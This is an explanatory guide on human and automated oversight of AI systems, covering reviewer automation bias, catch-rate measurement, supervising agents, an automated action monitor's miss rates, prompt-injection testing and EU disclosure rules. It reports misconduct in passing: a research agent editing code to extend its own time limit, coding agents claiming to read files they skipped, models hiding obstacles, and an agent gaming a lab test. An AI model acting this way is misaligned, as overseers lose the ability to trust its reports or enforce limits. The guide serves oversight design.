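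That 90% is a maximum, and the researchers deliberately biased the recommendations. But even people who rated the AI's advice as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions with severe bias. Each choice of three candidates could look defensible on its own, and the bias would appear only in the totals. The retailer therefore has to compare refusal rates between customer groups as well as review individual refusals.

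### When a person and an AI do better together

Reviewers can still make better decisions with AI than without it. In the study by Lane and colleagues, both groups with AI made better decisions than the people who screened alone. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking each question tested. Teachers with AI support tended to follow its suggestions and became more accurate, measured against an expert's classification. The model was 95% accurate, so following it was usually the right choice.

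Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams that checked whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams of people with AI assistance did better than AI-led teams, but no better than human-only teams.

A good combined result also doesn't prove that the person catches errors. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right in 80% of cases and the assistant in 95%. If the reviewer approves everything the assistant suggests, the pair will be right in 95% of cases, which looks like a 15-point improvement from teamwork. But the reviewer will have caught no errors, and the retailer could have had the same result from the assistant alone.

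### Designing the screen and the job

To reduce the assistant's influence, the retailer could hide its answer until the reviewer has read the complaint, looked at the photograph, checked the returns policy and chosen to pay or refuse. None of the four experiments tested this order, but the hiring study offers indirect support, because people who saw no recommendation did not favour either racial group. Reviewers should still see the assistant's answer before making a final decision, since Lane's evaluators did worse without AI than with it. Because the method is slow, the retailer might reserve it for account closures and large refused refunds, and record the reviewer's decision before and after the assistant's answer is shown. If reviewers often abandon a correct first decision, the retailer has direct evidence of automation bias.

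For other cases, the screen should show the evidence first. The photograph, the order, any memory notes and the relevant rule can go at the top, with the assistant's conclusion below and no paragraph arguing for it. Having the evidence somewhere on the page is not enough, since the Greek teachers had a complete checklist and the online workers had the rules. Quoting the one rule that decides the case may help, because a reviewer in a hurry is unlikely to search a ten-page policy.

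Caseload limits keep time pressure from undoing this work. The retailer has planned for 120 cases a day per reviewer. Any cases beyond that should wait or go to another trained team, and the software should never approve them automatically. Managers should also stop ranking reviewers by speed. However, extra time does not guarantee attention. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy, although people who took longer were more accurate once the analysis accounted for other differences. They did not assign people to work faster or slower, so the study cannot show how much extra time helps.

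A second reviewer can help if the two work separately. If each catches 75% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. In practice, they will tend to miss the same difficult cases. If half of the errors are easy, with a 95% catch rate, and half are hard, with a 55% catch rate, each reviewer still averages 75%, but together they miss about 10%. The gain shrinks further if the second reviewer can see the first one's decision. Agreement between two reviewers who have both seen the assistant's answer is also weak evidence, because the answer may have misled them in the same way. The retailer could use two reviewers for account closures and send disagreements to a supervisor.

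Recording reasons creates the audit trail that the ICO wants, but it can discourage refusals if only refusals require typing. Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those participants flagged fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though there was no difference in a fuller statistical model. If missed errors are the greater danger, approving and refusing should take equal work. A short reason that names a fact in the case, such as "photo shows crack, bought 12 days ago", is easier to check later than "reviewed and agreed".

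The evidence on preparing reviewers is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not, but self-reports are weaker evidence than errors caught. In the hiring study, people who first took a test of unconscious associations chose 13% more of the candidates the AI disfavoured. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people also need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* registers a randomised trial of training that includes teaching this.

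Beck's team found that a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, so a larger one might work, but it cannot help people apply a rule they do not understand. Choosing sceptical reviewers is also unreliable. Sceptics were more accurate in Beck's study, but Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the Greek teachers' low opinion of AI did not make them more vigilant. The retailer would do better to measure which errors its own reviewers catch.

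### Why the override rate proves little

Many companies measure review by the override rate, the share of all AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to collect because the software already logs every change, but it includes good and bad changes alike. The catch rate counts only the wrong outputs that reviewers stop.

Suppose three reviewers each see the same 200 decisions, of which 10 are wrong:

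| Reviewer | Wrong decisions stopped | Correct decisions changed | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | 2 of 190 | 5% | 80% |
| Ben | 2 of 10 | 8 of 190 | 5% | 20% |
| Cleo | 10 of 10 | 30 of 190 | 20% | 100% |

Ana and Ben have the same override rate, but Ana stops four times as many errors. Cleo stops them all and also spoils 30 correct decisions. In general, if e is the assistant's error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change:

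**override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f**

The same override rate can have different causes. A rate near zero could mean reviewers approve everything, or that the assistant made hardly any mistakes. A falling rate could mean the assistant has improved or the reviewers have become tired.

The override rate still has some use as a warning sign. If a reviewer agrees with 2,000 decisions in a row while colleagues handling similar cases reject 5%, a manager should find out why. But the manager should not set a target for overrides, because reviewers can meet it by changing correct decisions.

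### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

To calculate the catch rate, the retailer needs to know which outputs were wrong, including those the reviewers missed. A seeded error is a known mistake placed in the review queue for this purpose. The test works as follows:

1. Collect real errors from complaints, incidents and earlier checks, and sort them by type.
2. Build test cases that copy those errors, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, with invented customer details.
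3. Mark each test case in a way that the payment and messaging systems recognise but reviewers cannot see, and confirm that those systems block it.
4. Insert the cases at random times among ordinary work.
5. Count how many the reviewers stop, then remove the test cases from all business records.

Suppose the retailer seeds 200 errors in decisions on high-value refunds and its reviewers stop 150. The catch rate is 150 ÷ 200, or 75%. Another 200 cases would give a slightly different result by chance, so the team should also calculate a 95% interval:

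0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06

The true catch rate is therefore plausibly between about 69% and 81%. The range should be somewhat wider, because the formula treats the 200 results as independent even though a handful of reviewers produced them.

Now suppose the assistant makes 200 high-value refund decisions a day and gets 10 wrong. At a catch rate of 75%, reviewers stop 7 or 8 of the errors and approve the other 2 or 3, which adds up to about 75 in a 30-day month. The chance of stopping all ten on a given day is 0.75^10, or less than 6%. The retailer should not tell customers that human review prevents wrong refunds.

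The average may also conceal a serious weakness. The 200 results could break down like this:

| Type of seeded error | Seeded | Stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| Wrong order or item | 60 | 46 | 77% |
| Returns rule misapplied | 40 | 12 | 30% |

If most of the assistant's real mistakes involve the returns rule, about 7 of the 10 wrong decisions will get through, not 2 or 3. A test made up of easy errors would lead the retailer to think review works better than it does. The breakdown also suggests having software compare every purchase date with the return period, leaving reviewers to judge matters such as whether a photograph shows a manufacturing fault.

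The same figures are too imprecise for ranking staff. If five reviewers each receive 40 seeded errors and one catches 30, the 95% confidence interval for that person's catch rate runs from about 62% to 88%, so two reviewers with quite different scores may be equally good.

The team should also seed some difficult but correct decisions, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them. Without these, reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual.

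A measured catch rate also helps estimate how often the assistant errs. If reviewers catch 75% of errors and stop six genuine ones a day, the assistant is probably making about eight a day. The retailer can also use the measured rate, instead of a guess, as c in the 3/(c × n) bound on the error rate after reviewers find no errors in n cases.

### The side effects and ethics of seeding

Seeding the review queue with test cases changes the work being measured. With ten test cases a day, the test would take 20 days and use half an hour of reviewing time daily. It would also raise the share of wrong decisions in the queue from 5% to almost 10%. Reviewers who see errors more often may look harder for them, so the measured catch rate could be higher than the normal one. Two test cases a day would disturb the work less, but the test would take 100 days.

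Reviewers may also start to suspect that every strange case is a test, and could then refuse a customer's unusual but valid claim to avoid being caught out. Seeded cases should therefore look as ordinary as the errors they copy, and managers should watch for a rise in wrongly changed decisions during the test.

Seeding deceives employees somewhat, so the retailer should tell them beforehand that it places test cases in the queue, why, and who will see the results, but not which cases are tests. If staff have elected representatives, it should consult them first. Afterwards, it should show reviewers the errors they missed and explain them. If the retailer uses the scores for discipline, reviewers who fear a bad score will reject more cases to be safe or share descriptions of the test cases with one another, and the retailer will learn less about its review process.

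The invented test cases can also harm customers. Time spent on them delays real cases, so the retailer should run the test when reviewers have spare capacity. If the system processes a test case as real, it could pay out money or send someone a false accusation of fraud. If the retailer cannot reliably prevent this, it should run the test in a copy of the review system, although reviewers will then know they are being tested and will probably be more careful than usual.

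Another option, which avoids deception, is for experienced staff to independently recheck a random sample of real decisions that reviewers have already handled. This shows errors as they actually occur, but it is slow. If 5% of decisions are wrong, staff would have to recheck about 4,000 to come across 200 errors, and they would miss some of those. A smaller recheck still helps the team choose which mistakes the next set of seeded errors should copy.

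## Supervising AI agents that take actions

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, plans how to reach it and carries out the steps itself, using tools such as a payment system, a database or a web browser. Suppose the invented retailer turns its support assistant into an agent. When a customer reports a cracked kettle, the assistant looks up the order, checks the stock, books a courier, pays a refund and updates the customer's account. Each request leads to five actions, so 10,000 requests a day become 50,000 actions. If employees spent 20 seconds approving each action, they would need about 278 hours a day, or 47 people working six hours each.

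Approving actions one at a time can also hide mistakes. Suppose the assistant confuses two customers with the same name, changes the address on an order, and then proposes to send a replacement kettle. The reviewer sees an ordinary replacement going to the address on file and approves it. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to read the log of earlier steps, which can be very long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

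### How approval prompts lose their effect

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows developers approval prompts, which are on-screen requests to accept or refuse a single action. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

The steps users take to avoid approval prompts are better evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate, because most commands are probably safe and careful readers would approve them too. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed the prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with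 the prompts off. A company that asks for approval too often may therefore end up with less oversight than one that asks rarely.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, expects people who repeatedly approve actions to start out doing a good job, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compares them to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. Amazon instead holds the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the individual steps.

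Passi and Singh also think a person in the loop is not enough, but they put more of the blame on how companies design and deploy agents. In their view, people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and can limit its behaviour. Companies often provide a way to intervene but neglect these conditions, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. The employee who clicks "approve" then takes the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. Much of the evidence comes from fieldwork in one computational biology laboratory, so it shows in detail how oversight can fail but not how often.

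*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise agents for long periods lose the skills they need to judge the work. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and an agent trained on those approvals learns to sound confident. This is a position paper based on earlier research, and the loop is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to treat approvals as proof that an agent's work was correct.

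Companies need not stop using human reviewers. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, after it lost orders and revenue in a failure linked to an AI agent's advice. This fits with Brandwine's argument, because an experienced engineer examining a finished change has a very different job from someone clicking through hundreds of prompts.

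### What the Claude Code experiment found

To compare people's approval decisions with an automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The researchers recorded whether the tester approved the command and whether the automated check would have blocked it.

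The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
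| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the two stop 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points, and 110 dangerous commands still get past both.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed. They caught 6 of those 116 commands, but would have caught about 16 (13.6%) if the two sets of misses were unrelated. The same cases may be hard for both, as with two human reviewers.

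The testers also got worse during the session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. If the retailer keeps any approval prompts, it should therefore limit how many each person sees in a row. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and moving people between tasks.

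The experiment has important limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a command that deleted everything would not have harmed them. A developer whose own company's database is at risk might check more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The published results omit how many harmless commands the testers and the check would have blocked, and a check that refused everything would score 100% on this test. The 0.6-point gain also applies to people approving a stream of mostly routine prompts. A specialist who sees only a few difficult actions a day might add much more.

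Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

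This comparison covers people's own work, but Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes. Developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest tasks, which would make that mode look worse than it is. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, for example, the share of all sessions with serious harm would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for the automated check, reversing the result. Neither source of evidence is conclusive alone, but both favour the automated check over the way people typically use prompts.

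Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. It has a commercial interest in this result, because agents that stop less often get more done. At business customers that adopted the check, the people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes, though they had chosen to use it.

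### Limiting what an agent can reach

Some limits on an agent work without a human or an AI having to judge its actions correctly. One is a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system where an agent can work without reaching anything else. OpenAI described its coding agent Codex as running commands in a sandbox with network access off by default. If a command can't run there, the user can approve running it outside.

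The retailer could let its assistant draft new return-policy replies in a sandbox, using a copy of the customer database with invented names, so a bad draft would affect nobody. But the assistant cannot pay a real refund from there, and every connection to a live system weakens the protection. Anthropic similarly says that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of work to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

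Permission rules set which actions can go ahead in the live systems, which need approval and which the software refuses. They work best when they are narrow: "may read the order the customer is asking about" is much safer than "may read orders". Broad rules can defeat the purpose. Many Claude Code users, for example, allowed any program written in a common programming language to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Anthropic's automated mode ignores these broad rules while it is on.

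An absolute prohibition applies even if a user asks for the action. Claude Code's automated mode has such a prohibition on sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave the mode or run the command personally. The retailer might prohibit the assistant from exporting the customer list, changing its own permissions or deleting payment records. These prohibitions should be few, since staff will look for ways to switch off a control that regularly blocks legitimate work.

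According to The Next Web, Amazon combines several of these limits: fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine says an agent that lacks permission for one step may look for another route to the same goal, and that Amazon gets much better results when it also tells the agent why the action would do harm. The retailer should limit permissions and explain the harm, because an explanation may change what the agent tries next but cannot block it.

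### Having software check each action

Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, uses a second AI model in place of most approval prompts. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the developer can review later.
2. For riskier actions, such as running shell commands or contacting outside services, a fast filter decides whether to object. It errs on the side of blocking.
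3. If the filter objects, the model looks at the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software returns to manual approval. If no user is there to ask, it ends the task.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the model to approve an action. This precaution is sensible because written rationales also swayed the human evaluators in the study by Lane and colleagues.

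The check also has to determine what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds a job with a similar name and tries to delete it. The check should block this, because the job might belong to someone else. The retailer's assistant could make the same mistake if a customer with three open orders wrote "cancel my order".

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second look in step 3 cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 17% is not directly comparable with the 11% from the August experiment, which used a later version of the check and different test cases.

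If the retailer's check performed similarly, it would block about 200 harmless actions out of 50,000 a day. The fast filter alone would block about 4,250. If the assistant also attempted 40 dangerous actions a day, a miss rate of 11% to 17% would let about four to seven through. If half of the 200 harmless blocks went to staff because the assistant found no other way to help the customer, one reviewer could handle those 100 cases in five hours a day, at three minutes each.

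The fallback in step 5 limits how long an agent can keep trying after repeated refusals. It also brings in a person when something unusual is happening, so the screen should show what the agent was trying to do and why the check refused it. Overnight, when the retailer has no reviewers on duty, the assistant should end the task and tell the customer when someone will take over.

Outside testing partly supports the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, found that the check missed 12% of simulated attacks before improvements and 7% after. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material it reads. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode.

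That clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate if all 720 attempts are independent, but ten runs of one scenario are not. Counting the 72 scenarios instead raises the bound to about 4%. Even without the check, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

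Critics object to relying on one AI model to judge another. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He would rather find practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Two models with similar training might also misunderstand an instruction in the same way, so that the second approves the first one's mistake.

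Anthropic says using the check is much safer than running an agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on) themselves. For the retailer, these would include changing the refund rules for every customer or moving the payment database. Such changes are rare enough for an engineer to examine each one properly.

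### Approving a whole plan

An agent can present its plan before it starts instead of interrupting a person at every step. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, though it does not show that they catch more dangerous actions. A developer may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or another approach would be neater.

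Suppose the retailer overcharged 3,000 customers for delivery in October, by no more than 6 euros each, and wants the assistant to refund them. Approving 3,000 separate refunds would be tedious, and each would look fine. A useful plan would show the head of support:

- how the assistant will identify the customers, with a few examples of people it will include and exclude;
- the largest single refund and the maximum total, here 6 euros and 18,000 euros;
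- which systems it will change and which steps it cannot undo;
- what it will do if a payment fails or a customer has closed their account.

After the head of support approves the plan, the software should turn it into temporary permissions. The assistant can then pay only the 3,000 listed accounts, once each, up to the agreed amounts, and must ask again before doing anything else. Without this step, the head of support has approved a written plan, but the software doesn't hold the assistant to it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. This is risky because agents often change their plans as they work.

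An agent can have a good plan and produce a plausible result but still do the work badly. Passi and Singh describe an agent that had to calculate the average speed of each fly in an experiment and then average the results across the group. It used only one fly. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. The retailer's refunds could likewise add up to the expected total while hundreds of customers received the wrong amount, so the retailer should check the first 50 refunds individually before the rest go out.

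Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review for work that the company can hold back until it is complete. The agent finishes a logical unit of work, and the reviewer sees all the changes together before they take effect. This would suit a rewrite of the retailer's 40 standard replies about returns, because a reviewer could notice if two contradict each other.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, the model makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits on consequential decisions. The retailer, rather than the model, should define which decisions are consequential. The retailer already has a list of high-severity actions, and the software can require an answer before the model takes any of them.

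### Stopping an agent

A stop control has to work even when the agent is malfunctioning, so it should not depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent could ignore "stop" typed into the conversation, so the retailer needs a way to cut off its access to the payment system. The retailer also needs to be able to stop a single task, one type of action (such as refunds) or every agent at once, because staff may hesitate to act if their only option is to shut down customer support.

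Giving each agent a separate identity makes this easier. Amazon does so, and its activity log records whether an employee took an action or an agent took it on the employee's behalf. With a similar arrangement, the retailer could see which actions were the agent's and withdraw that agent's access without locking out the person it works for.

Agents need to be stopped quickly because they keep working while people decide what to do. At 50,000 actions a day, the retailer's assistant takes about 35 actions a minute. If staff need ten minutes to find the right person and get permission to stop it, the assistant will take about 350 more actions in that time. The retailer should run a practice stop every few months, time it, and count the actions the assistant completed after someone first raised the alarm.

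Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They recommend that organisations specify in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, inspect its records and order it to repeat the work. Whoever takes over also needs a list of half-finished tasks. Otherwise, a customer who has been sent a return label but no refund may have to discover the problem herself.

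Developers can also train models to accept being stopped. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

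The second of those rules addresses a problem that developers have already seen. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test of Sakana AI's system for automating scientific research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. Under Microsoft's rule, it should have reported that it could not finish in time. But a rule for a model's behaviour does not enforce itself, so the time limit should also be set where the agent cannot edit it.

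### Getting an honest account of blocked work

An agent that fails a task safely still has to tell people that it failed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, its new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. On most other alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the new models performed about as well as the older one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) does not find this very reassuring, because he already thought GPT-6 Astra was badly aligned.

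Other companies' agents have similar problems. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review code or documents, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. When agents did not disclose that they had skipped files, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file.

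Instructions like OpenAI's are easy to add and worth having. The retailer could tell its assistant to finish every task by listing what it did, what it could not do, what stopped it and what it assumed. Such instructions make omissions less common but don't eliminate them, so the software should also compile a list of failed and blocked actions from the logs and show it beside the assistant's summary. If the assistant writes "refund issued" but the payment system has recorded a rejected payment, the message to the customer should follow the payment system's record.

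Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving agents tasks they cannot complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether they admit failure. In a test copy of the system, the retailer could ask its assistant to refund an order that does not exist. The retailer should repeat such tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions, and count a confident confirmation of the refund as a serious error even though no money has moved.

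## Telling people they are dealing with AI

Customers also need to know that the assistant is a machine. Article 50 of the AI Act has required this in the EU since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July are detailed enough for a team to use as a design brief. The provider, here the retailer, must build the notice into the system and keep it there for as long as the system is in use.

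### Who needs a notice, and when

The duty covers AI systems meant to interact directly with people. A single question and answer counts as interaction, and the system may start the exchange. The duty doesn't cover a fixed out-of-office reply, which isn't AI, or a system that only ranks the products on a page, because customers cannot converse with it.

It is harder to tell whether a notice is needed when AI and staff share a conversation. An employee who uses AI to help write replies is still the person talking to the customer, so no notice is necessary. But AI-written messages need a notice unless a person has properly reviewed them and sent them as the customer's main contact. An employee who forwards every draft after a glance would probably not meet that test, and a company cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that an employee could have stepped in. The retailer should therefore show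 who wrote each message, especially when a conversation passes from the assistant to an employee and back.

People other than customers also need to be told they are dealing with AI. If the assistant emails a courier firm to arrange a collection, the clerk who opens the email has the same right to know as the customer.

The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The guidelines are less clear about returning customers. Under one passage, a single prominent notice before a person's first contact with the system is usually enough, but under another, at least one notice should appear at the start of each session. The retailer should follow the stricter version, since it takes only one line of text and several members of a household may share an account.

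### What counts as a notice

A notice must be easy to spot, understand and tell apart from the text around it. The Commission doesn't prescribe a technique, but it recommends plain words at the start of the conversation, close to the box where people type, and, where appropriate, a label that stays on screen. Because anyone can use the retailer's website, the design must also work for children, older people and people with disabilities, even if the retailer doesn't aim its products at them.

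Each of the following is insufficient alone:

- **Terms and conditions, a manual or a web address.** Many people never read them, so they can only supplement a notice in the conversation.
- **An invisible watermark or hidden file data.** Software can detect these, but the customer cannot see them.
- **The word "assistant", or a human-looking character.** Shops have human assistants too, and a smiling portrait makes the confusion worse.
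- **A site-wide statement that the company uses AI.** This leaves the customer guessing whether AI wrote the reply in front of her.
- **A technical description such as "this system uses LLMs".** LLM stands for large language model, and many customers would not know that this means no person is replying.

The retailer calls its product a "support assistant", so the name cannot serve as the notice.

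### The exception for obvious cases

A provider can leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. The provider first has to work out who is likely to use the system, including people it did not have in mind, and then what an average member of that audience would realise. The Commission wants there to be "almost no doubt left", and it is not enough that most people have heard of chatbots.

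Coding assistants available only to professional developers qualify for the exception for obvious AI interactions, as do internal tools for trained staff and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. Helpdesk chatbots that customers may mistake for people do not qualify, so the retailer needs a notice. The guidelines also rule out the exception where vulnerable members of the public might find the interaction less obvious. Read strictly, that excludes nearly every consumer product, but the Commission accepts the exception for AI that helps people operate a home appliance, which children and older people also use. A company that relied on the exception for a consumer product would be taking a legal risk just to avoid adding a one-sentence notice. The only other exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime.

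### When one notice is not enough

Most conversations need only one notice. The Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to forget or be misled, or where forgetting could do more harm. Its examples include conversations with children or older people, long exchanges with someone in distress, AI companions that users may become attached to, and advice about money, insurance, law or health.

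It also includes complaints handling, which a retailer could easily overlook. The customer with the kettle was making a complaint, so a shop's support tool may need to give reminders in many ordinary conversations.

The guidelines set no interval for reminding customers that they are dealing with AI. Instead of using a fixed interval, the retailer could show a reminder when a customer opens a complaint, when the assistant offers or refuses money, and when it takes over again from an employee. The assistant must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

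Before every release, teams can test whether the assistant falsely claims to be human. They might ask it in 300 different ways whether it is human, including jokes, misspellings and questions in the middle of an angry complaint. If it never claims to be a person, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% for the true rate of false answers, provided the questions resemble those that customers ask.

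### What agents must disclose

An agent has to disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Agents book, buy and negotiate, so the people they deal with need to know who is responsible for the result. When a provider cannot predict whom an agent will contact, as is often the case, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever the agent is reasonably likely to meet a person. Messages that pass only between machines need no disclosure.

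An agent also has to identify itself to the people instructing it, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation and reporting. It should do the same when it relies on another AI system's output. For example, if the retailer's agent accepts a damage assessment from the courier's AI, the employee approving the refund should see that no person has looked at the kettle.

A fraudster could write "I am acting for this shop" just as easily. The Commission therefore suggests credentials that the recipient can check, such as those held in the EU's digital identity wallets. Until these are common, it would help to send the email from the retailer's own domain and give a phone number that the recipient can find independently.

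### Sample notices for the support assistant

In chat, the retailer could open with:

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. It can look up orders and pay refunds. You can type "employee" to reach our staff between 8 am and 8 pm.

The notice starts with "AI system" because a customer may read only the first few words. "Not a person" helps anyone unsure what AI means. Customers learn from the second sentence that the system can affect their money, so they have a reason to read its answers carefully. The notice includes opening hours because a promise of human help at midnight would be false. A small "AI" label stays beside the typing box, and the assistant has no human name or photograph.

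Before a customer accepts something in settlement of a complaint, a reminder appears beside the button:

> An AI system made this offer. You can ask an employee to check it before you decide.

This puts the reminder where it can affect a decision. It would have given the customer with the kettle a reason to pause, but she still wouldn't have known about the memory note.

By phone, the system says before asking anything:

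> Hello, you've reached customer service. You are talking to an AI system, not a person. To speak to an employee, say "employee".

Callers cannot see a label, and a modern synthetic voice gives them few clues that they are talking to AI. The Commission regards a tone as useful, particularly for people with impaired sight, but not enough without spoken words. The notice uses short sentences to suit a bad line or a caller who is hard of hearing. The system repeats it after an interruption or a transfer, and outside opening hours it offers to arrange a callback.

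When the agent emails the courier firm, the sender's name is "Customer service AI agent" and the message begins:

> An AI agent acting for our shop wrote and sent this email. No employee has checked it. The agent can agree to collection costs of up to 15 euros. For anything else, please call our logistics team.

The label is at the top because the clerk may never scroll down to a signature. Naming the shop tells the clerk who is responsible. Stating the spending limit stops the firm from relying on a promise the agent had no power to make, and the software should enforce the same limit. The second sentence must be true of each message, so the software should add it only when the log shows no human review.

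### Rules for companion chatbots in the United States

Some US states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which offer conversation and something like friendship. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, has applied since January 2026. New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier. The main differences from the EU rules are:

| | EU, Article 50 | California, SB 243 | New York |
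|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that interacts directly with people | Companion chatbots | AI companions |
| First notice | Always, unless obvious | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | At the start, but no more than once a day |
| Reminders | In riskier contexts, with no fixed interval | At least every three hours for known minors | At least every three hours for all users |
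| Customer service bots | Covered | Exempt if used only for that | Exempt if used solely for that |
| Consequences | Fines by regulators | Lawsuits by people who suffer injury | Civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

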